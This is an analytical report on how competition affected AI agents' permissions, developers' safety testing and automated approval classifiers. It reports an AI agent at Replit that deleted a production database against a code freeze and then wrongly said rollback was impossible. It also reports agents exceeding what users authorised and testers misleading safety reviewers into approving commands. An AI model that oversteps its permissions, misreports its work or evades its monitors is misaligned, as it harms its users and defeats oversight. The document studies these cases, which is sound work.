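These predictions rested on arguments rather than measurements. Shavit and colleagues also thought that the difficulty of testing for unforeseen situations might slow the arrival of agents, as it had significantly slowed that of self-driving cars. The example of self-driving cars shows that competition to sell a technology does not always get it into use before it is reliable.

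Shavit and colleagues advised keeping people in charge of the most important decisions. A user should approve actions such as large, irreversible payments, with enough context to understand each one. Companies should forbid some actions and could make an agent stop at intervals until a person renews its permission. For actions that are easy to undo, a record the user can read afterwards may be enough. They already worried that people who had to approve many actions would become a "rubber stamp", and asked whether minimum review times would help. They did not cover ways to stop attackers from hijacking an agent. OpenAI gives its current advice in the 2026 guide to agent security.

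### Coding agents stop asking

Programming was a natural place for agents to gain authority. The Claude model that scored 14.9% on OSWorld in October 2024 solved 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, up from 33.4% for its predecessor. Failures also do less damage in programming than in many other jobs, since a programmer can test the code and return to an earlier version.

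As agents improved, approval prompts became a bigger drawback. Suppose an agent needs 100 commands to finish a task and each approval takes ten seconds. The programmer then spends about 17 minutes on approvals. Somebody has to watch an agent that usually goes wrong at the third command anyway, so the prompts hardly matter. But they matter a great deal once the agent can finish the task alone, because they keep the programmer from doing something else in the meantime.

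Respondents to LangChain's 2024 survey talked about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, more than any other agent application. By default, Cursor's agent asked before running a command in the terminal, the window where programmers type instructions to a computer. On 17 December 2024, Cursor (2024) introduced "Yolo Mode", which let the agent run terminal commands automatically. Unless something else restricts it, a command can delete files or use passwords stored on the machine. Turning on this one setting could therefore move an agent from the second level of authority to near the fourth.

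Agents also gained easier access to company systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other software, which Anthropic released in November 2024. The owner of a billing system, for example, can set up a small program called an MCP server that lists and describes the available actions, such as "look up invoice" and "issue refund". The AI application passes the list to the model, which chooses an action and supplies the details, and the server then carries out the action. Connecting ten AI applications to 50 company systems could require 500 separate connectors without a common standard, but with one it takes 50 servers and an addition to each of the ten applications.

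MCP saves programmers the work of building each connection, but someone still has to decide which actions an agent needs and what credentials the server should hold. It therefore reduces the work of granting access more than the work of reviewing it. Cursor added MCP support in version 0.45, along with blocklists that teams could configure. In the next version, described in Cursor's *0.46.x · Changelog*, Yolo Mode could also run MCP tools automatically. The user still had to press "continue" after 25 uses of a tool.

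Later changes increased what agents could do alone in some cases and reduced it in others. A user complained in *Auto-Run in Agent Mode*, a post on Cursor's forum, that even with automatic running on, the agent still asked before running commands that were not on an approved list. In July 2025 Cursor replaced its denylists for automatic running with allowlists, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. This reduced what an agent could do alone, because an allowlist lets through only the commands that somebody has approved, while a denylist lets through everything except the dangerous commands that somebody thought of in advance.

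Cursor has since added a "Run everything" setting and agents that finish long tasks without human intervention. *Cursor 3.6 Adds Auto-review*, published by VibecodedThis, reported that Cursor introduced a mode in May 2026 in which an AI classifier judges risky actions. Anthropic also changed the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, in 2026.

Cursor announced Yolo Mode in one line, without giving a reason. The forum complaint suggests that convenience mattered, since the user wanted fewer interruptions. Competition may have contributed too, because a company that fears losing customers to another editor has more reason to give them the convenience they ask for.

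### Shopify's instruction to use AI

Some employees were also told to use these tools. In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, emailed his staff about AI. He published the email on 7 April, according to Willison (2025), and the full text is now on the company's careers site as *Reflexive AI usage* (Shopify, 2025). Lütke wrote that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify" and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more staff or resources first had to show why they could not do the work with AI. Nolan (2025) reported this as a condition on all new hiring. Lütke also asked teams to imagine their area as if autonomous AI agents were already part of the team.

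He named no competitor, though he wrote that Shopify needed to be "absolutely ahead" to give its merchants the best tools, and he called stagnation "slow-motion failure". Both phrases suggest a fear of falling behind, but he wrote more about his enthusiasm for AI and what it could do for merchants.

Lütke's instructions concerned how much employees used AI and set no rules for an agent's authority. He listed coding tools that were ready for use, including Cursor and Claude Code, but did not discuss which company systems they could reach or who should review them. An employee whose performance review includes AI use may be quicker to accept a broad permission that gets the work done, but the email is not evidence that this happened. One chief executive's reasons also may not be typical.

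### The Replit database deletion

An incident in July 2025 showed how much damage an agent could do when a basic separation was missing. Replit is an online service where people build software with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, was using it to make a web app. According to a news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days, built the whole app on Replit and kept its database there.

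Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from making changes, but it deleted a database of business executives' contact details anyway. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin reported in an 18 July post that LatestLY reproduced.

Software companies normally keep the production database, which holds the real data, separate from the development database, where programmers test changes. Replit had not enforced this separation. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, so it could not make up for the missing separation.

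A model that followed instructions more reliably might have left the database alone. But no model could have deleted the real data if the agent's credentials had given access only to the development database. AI developers' pre-release tests, some of which became shorter in 2025, would not have revealed how Replit had connected its databases. Checking those connections was the job of Replit's own security review.

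Replit's fixes covered access as well as recovery. In a post quoted in The Stack, Masad said his staff had worked over the weekend and begun to roll out automatic separation of the two kinds of database. They were also preparing staging environments, where users can test changes before applying them to the real system. Fortune (2025) reported improvements to the rollback system and a new planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause, according to NDTV.

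The agent's explanation was of little use. When Lemkin asked what had happened, its reply, quoted by Tom's Hardware, was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Shavit and colleagues had warned in 2023 that the reasons an agent gives afterwards are likely to be made up. This agent had already been wrong about the rollback, a claim Lemkin could check by trying one.

The incident supports one part of the claim about competition, because Replit deployed an agent before an important access control was complete. It does not show why Replit did so. In the quoted parts of his post, Masad mentioned no rival and did not explain why the separation had been missing. Adding it may not have been very difficult, since his staff started within days, but they could have been working on it already.

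Customer pressure did have a visible effect. Lemkin publicly asked how anyone could use Replit in production if it ignored orders and deleted databases, and Masad responded with an apology and repairs. This fits Askell and colleagues' argument that reputational risk can encourage safety, though here it did so only after the agent had deleted the data.

### Limited trust at the end of 2025

Most companies were still reluctant to let agents run their central operations. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems. Only 6% fully trusted agents to carry out essential business processes from start to finish, while 43% trusted them only with routine tasks and 39% limited them to supervised uses or complex work outside the core business. But 86% said their companies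 planned to spend more on agents over the next two years.

The survey measured trust, which may differ from the permissions agents had. A company can distrust its agent and still give it a credential that grants too much access, because many employees do not know what a credential covers. LangChain's later survey nevertheless suggests that reliability was still the main constraint. KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* reports that about a third of respondents named quality as the top barrier. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, security was the second most cited barrier among organisations with at least 2,000 employees, at 24.9%.

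## April 2025 to February 2026: developers shorten tests and qualify their promises

Developers were changing how they checked the models behind AI agents while most companies were still deciding how far to trust the agents. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Four days later, OpenAI published a policy that lets it relax some safeguards if a rival doesn't use them. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason.

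### From six months to a few days

The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. It reported that the people who assess the risks of OpenAI's models had recently been given only days to do so, that the tests had become less thorough, and that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into them. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester thought OpenAI should have been growing more cautious.

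When a reporter later asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models with less training than before, so it can release them more often and wants tests that suit the faster pace.

The evidence that tests became shorter is fairly good, since eight people described the change and OpenAI's account of its own methods is consistent with theirs. The size of the reduction is less certain because the report compares the longest testing period with the shortest, and a small update needs less testing than a new kind of model.

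The evidence about the cause is weaker. City AM wrote that OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but this was the newspaper's own explanation, and the tester it quoted did not mention any rivals. OpenAI pointed to its training methods. A monopoly with the same methods might also release models more often, though it would have less reason to deny its testers another week.

Later figures are scarce and measure different things:

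| What the period covers | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4 (2023), according to the Financial Times | Six months |
| OpenAI's safety tests of newer models (early 2025), according to the Financial Times | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| METR's measurement of one model's time horizon (2026) | At least one to two weeks |
| Outside reviewers' comments on an Anthropic risk report (policy from February 2026) | 30 days |

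A tester with less than a week could not have finished even METR's measurement.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's framework deals with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It therefore does not cover a shop's wrong refunds, even if there are many. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up AI's own development. Goldman and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI removed a fourth, persuasion, from the list and now handles it through other policies.

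Each kind of ability has two thresholds. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

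To check whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. It decides in advance what score would be a warning sign. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for a "deep dive". This may involve experts attacking the model, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. If the scores stay below the warning level, the committee may recommend no further action. A model can therefore be released after automated tests alone, which makes a test period of a few days possible.

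The clause on competitors applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
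- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning is easiest to see with misuse, where a terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unprotected model gains little by getting past OpenAI's safeguards. It works badly for an agent that does harm on its own, because a rival's poorly controlled agent does not make OpenAI's agent any less likely to attack a computer system. OpenAI's listed safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) include limiting its authority by restricting its permissions. The first condition should prevent OpenAI from relaxing that safeguard to match a rival, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

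The third condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on how careful the rival is. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2. If OpenAI met the other conditions, it could drop to 3. Any other developer with the same rule could do the same, so the least careful company would set the minimum for them all.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the risk that other companies' models already create. The three conditions for a formal adjustment do not apply to this judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

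OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to changes among leading developers. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals and wanted room to respond, but it is no evidence that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard. OpenAI would have to announce any formal use of the clause, so that use should be easy to date.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

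Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, linking levels of model ability to sets of safeguards. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

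Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The paused developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

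Anthropic was more direct in public statements. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

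This is better evidence about cause than the report on OpenAI's tests, because Anthropic itself named its rivals as a reason for the decision. But in its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

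A monopoly would also have faced that last problem, and might also have rewritten a promise that could stop its work indefinitely. But it could have paused without anyone else taking the lead, so competition seems to have been a cause of the change, though probably not the only one. The blogger thezvi similarly thinks, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that press reports blaming competitive pressure are oversimplified but not wrong. He also reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

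One weakness of Anthropic's argument is that any developer can use it. If each company considers itself the responsible one, each can conclude that pausing would only help the others. Anthropic's experience also suggests that one company's promise can influence its rivals. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own, and that its staff built better safeguards because of the policy. It introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost.

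### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, record all critical development work and test its safeguards more thoroughly, but it does not promise to meet the recommended standard alone.

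Anthropic sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its progress toward them, but does not treat them as binding. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe those rivals' abilities and safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report.

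Anthropic will still delay a model in some circumstances. Its commitments depend on what competitors are doing, and the two that involve a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which meet its threshold for dramatically faster AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
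| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

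The last row follows from the other three, though it is not in Anthropic's list. It describes when competitive pressure is strongest. The second row requires strong evidence. If Anthropic had four such competitors and was independently 90% sure about each, it would be only 66% sure about all four, just below the 68% needed to make Safe the better choice in the two-player game.

### What a six-week test would cost

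The research group Epoch AI counts 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks.

Suppose a developer tests a new model for one week, releases it and leads for seven weeks. Testing for six weeks instead would delay the release by five weeks. If the next rival still released on schedule, the developer would lead for two weeks, about 70% less time. With the same delay, a model that would otherwise have led for five weeks or less would never lead. If the test took as long as GPT-4's, about three other models would probably take the lead before the release.

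A developer loses time in the lead when it tests for longer than its rivals do, so if every developer added the same five weeks, the order of releases would not change and none would lose that time. A developer could also lose less time by starting the tests on an unfinished version, but the results would then describe a slightly different model from the one it released.

It is unclear how much money the lost weeks are worth. Customers may not switch every time the leader changes, since each switch requires a new review. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it was holding back its next model. This suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much damage, though share prices can rise for many reasons. OpenAI, however, has said that its own pause in 2026 hurt its competitive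 position, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Whether faster tests can replace longer ones

A shorter test is not necessarily worse, because software can run many more trials in the same time. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 runs, about as many as METR uses, has a 90% chance of missing it. With 30,000 runs the chance falls to 5%, and a developer with enough computers could finish that many short tasks in days. The developer would also need software that recognises the mistake.

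Automation can also do some work that used to need many people. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system built to find jailbreaks at least as well as all of the hundreds of paid participants together. Anthropic compared the system with the searches that outsiders made between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. This supports OpenAI's case for automated tests, but Anthropic evaluated its own system, and the task was narrow, with successes that are relatively easy to recognise.

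Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer use those tests to argue that the biological risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

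More time can improve even ordinary tests. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its own deadline and reported that the delay had helped its staff better bring out the model's full abilities. The company then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushing them. Anthropic (2026) still lists the benefit of the delay among the lessons of the policy's first year.

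Other failures appear only after long use. An employee, for instance, may gradually get into the habit of approving refunds without reading them. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may record a customer's false claim in March and act on it in May. Adding computers does little to shorten tests for these failures, because the tests have to last long enough for people's habits or the agent's notes to change.

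Developers can collect some of this evidence through staged release, giving a model to a small group before offering it to everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Employees can then find problems that the tests missed while fewer people are exposed to them. However, OpenAI's programmers use an agent differently from a shop's refund staff, and any harm from those problems falls on the early users. Staged release can justify a shorter test before the first stage only if the developer waits long enough for problems to appear before starting the next stage.

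### The policies in December 2026

Both policies apparently remained in force in early December 2026, though each company had changed its practice. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after a new model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The April 2025 version, including the clause on competitors, seems to be the latest published. In November OpenAI wrote that it now required safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI had therefore made its checks more demanding while still facing competition, but only after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

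Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July, does not restore the pledge to pause or change the commitments that depend on competitors. But the policy now also says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dropping the pledge evidently did not prevent a pause, though it left the decision to the company's judgement at the time. Anthropic also plans to publish proposals on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

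## 2026: software replaces people in approving agents' actions

Six days before Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how much its customers let agents do alone. The company's researchers analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Many programmers had already stopped approving each action. Within months, Anthropic and its rivals were selling software that approved actions in their place.

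### What users let Claude Code do

At the time of the study, Claude Code by default prompted users for approval before it changed a file or ran a command, but users could turn the prompts off. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Claude Code did not yet have a software reviewer, so without manual approval an action went ahead unless a sandbox or a user-written rule stopped it.

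Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also cannot undo an action that is already complete, such as a refund.

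The comparison between new and experienced users covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start, which weakens the comparison.

The longest turns also grew longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

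The figure rose steadily across Anthropic's model releases. If better models were the only reason for the longer runs, it should have jumped with each stronger model and stayed level in between. The steady rise points to causes that change gradually, and Anthropic suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code.

More capable models can produce gradual growth, though, because a programmer may need weeks to learn what a new model can do. The chart also shows a seven-day average, which softens any jump. The growth was not entirely smooth either. The AI newsletter Latent Space pointed to a dip when the number of users doubled in early 2026, followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Such a rebound would be expected if more capable models caused the growth.

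The smooth growth is therefore moderate evidence that capability was not the only cause, but it is weak evidence about the role of competition, because Anthropic did not know which users worked for companies with aggressive rivals. Habit and trust could also explain the growth, and some of the trust was probably deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

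### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI found that an AI reviewer of its own coding agent approved 99.1% of requests, a rate that boredom cannot explain. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, but only 3% of individual requests. This difference is more informative, and suggests that people judge the plan and then approve the commands that follow with little scrutiny.

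By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission. Many of these rules covered every command that starts with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything by writing a Python program to do it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

OpenAI found similar rules among its own employees. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval prompts make an agent less safe, because frustrated users turn off the sandbox, write rules that are too broad or approve commands they do not understand. For these users, a software reviewer may be stricter than the arrangement it replaces.

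### How Claude Code's default changed

In Anthropic's version of automatic approval, called "auto mode", a classifier replaces the user in approving actions. The classifier is a second AI model that sorts proposed actions into acceptable and risky ones. Anthropic launched auto mode in March as a research preview, an early release for trial use, and advised people to use it in isolated environments (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)). Less than five months later, it was the default for most individual subscribers.

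| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview for customers on the Team plan |
| 1–5 June | Available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms |
| 10 July | Generally available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week |
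| By 12 November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, including Enterprise |

In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for its largest customers, those on the Enterprise plan, to give administrators time to review the change. It said it planned to make auto mode the default there within about a month. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode was the default on only three plans in late August and on all plans by 12 November. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, confirms that auto mode is the default on all plans in version 2.1.283 and later.

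Administrators can still turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Manual approval is the default for organisations that Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for unattended runs. In unattended runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has arranged another way to grant it. In November Anthropic also made automatic judging of risky actions the default for new agents on its managed service, so customers who want no check must now ask for that.

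Auto mode gives an agent more authority if a person was previously approving each command, and less if nothing was checking them. In auto mode, Claude Code also ignores users' broadest allow rules, such as the one for "python", so that the classifier checks the commands they cover.

### How the classifier reaches a decision

Claude can read files without the classifier's approval, and it can also edit files in the project's own folder because a programmer can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including terminal commands, requests to websites and the use of connected systems.

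The classifier receives what the user wrote and the actions Claude has proposed, but not Claude's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that Claude could not use them to win approval. It checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise Claude to delete copies of the code on a shared server.

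In the March version of the classifier, a fast first stage gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasoned about the actions the first had flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

With the second stage, auto mode wrongly blocks fewer actions but also misses more of the dangerous ones. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together blocked only 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

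In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The same problem could arise with the shop's refund agent. An employee who writes "sort out this customer's account" has not clearly agreed to a change of bank details.

### The tests behind the August default

Before the August change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

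The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, and it appeared even though no one in the test was losing customers to a rival.

Using both checks would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone. A more attentive reviewer might have caught many more of the missed commands.

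Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Claude did serious harm without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

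Anthropic also reports that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). But these users chose auto mode themselves, and the most productive programmers may have chosen it first.

### Objections to the tests

Anthropic sells the product, ran or paid for all of these tests, and could choose which results to publish. But it did publish the 17% miss rate, and it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Outside testers have also got harmful actions past auto mode, even after Anthropic strengthened it.

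The testers were also a weak standard of comparison because they were not working on their own code and would not have had to repair any damage. A programmer with a real database at risk might have been more careful. Anthropic can reply that it meant to compare auto mode with ordinary use, and that real users' settings show little sign of careful review. This is a fair answer for programmers who face dozens of prompts a day. It is less convincing for an employee who approves five large refunds, although even the testers who were still fresh missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

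The flagged sessions are the weakest part of the evidence because they are not a random sample. The percentages alone don't show which mode produces more seriously harmful sessions overall. If Anthropic's safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 4,000 auto mode sessions out of equal totals, for example, the reported rates would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 96 in auto mode.

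Some users also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before Claude sends reviews to colleagues. If many people do this, manual sessions will be more likely than auto mode sessions to involve a production database that Claude could damage, so they will look more dangerous even if the manual checks work well.

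The experiment with the paid testers avoids that problem because people and software judged the same commands. It supports the narrower conclusion that software catches obviously dangerous commands far more often than people clicking through prompts do.

### Safer per action and safer overall

A lower miss rate reduces total harm only if the number of dangerous attempts does not grow too much. Suppose that with manual approval an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions. At the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, 864 of them go through. At auto mode's miss rate of 11%, only 110 would. But if automatic approval leads people to use agents so much more that the number of attempts rises to about 7,900, the total is back where it began:

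86.4 / 11 ≈ 7.9.

Beyond that point, automatic approval lets through more dangerous actions in total, though each attempt is still much less likely to succeed. The multiple depends on how good the human reviewers were, so the table below gives it for the testers and for several hypothetical reviewers. The last column uses the 17% miss rate from March, which may be more realistic when the user's wishes are unclear.

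| Share of dangerous actions that human reviewers catch | Break-even increase if software misses 11% | Break-even increase if software misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 7.9 times | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 95% | 0.5 times | 0.3 times |

In the last row, the software lets more through even if people use agents no more than before.

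A 7.9-fold increase is a lot for one programmer. If dangerous attempts rose only as much as pull requests did, by 25%, the number that got through would fall from 864 to about 138. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is mostly because the prompts are gone, and it does not mean that Claude does nine times as much work.

Use could still grow considerably in other ways. The engineer at Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once, and one agent that he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, all 550 employees have Claude Code, including non-programmers. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Some of this growth would have happened with manual approval too, so the calculation should include only the growth that automatic approval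 causes.

The calculation also treats every missed action as equally harmful. An agent that deletes the wrong records at 11 p.m. may keep working from the damaged data until somebody arrives in the morning. If unattended mistakes did twice as much damage on average, the break-even increase for Anthropic's testers would fall from 7.9 to about 3.9. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether total harm has risen or fallen.

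### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in late April, about a month after Anthropic's launch. Cursor's version followed in May. Three competing products gained much the same feature within about ten weeks.

Codex depends more on its sandbox. By default it can change files only in the project's folder and a temporary folder, and it has no internet access. It needs approval for anything outside those limits. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review handled them instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

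In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. That is close to the 89% for Claude Code, but the two companies used different cases, so the numbers do not show which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. The agent still gains authority, because it can now take some actions outside the sandbox without a person's approval.

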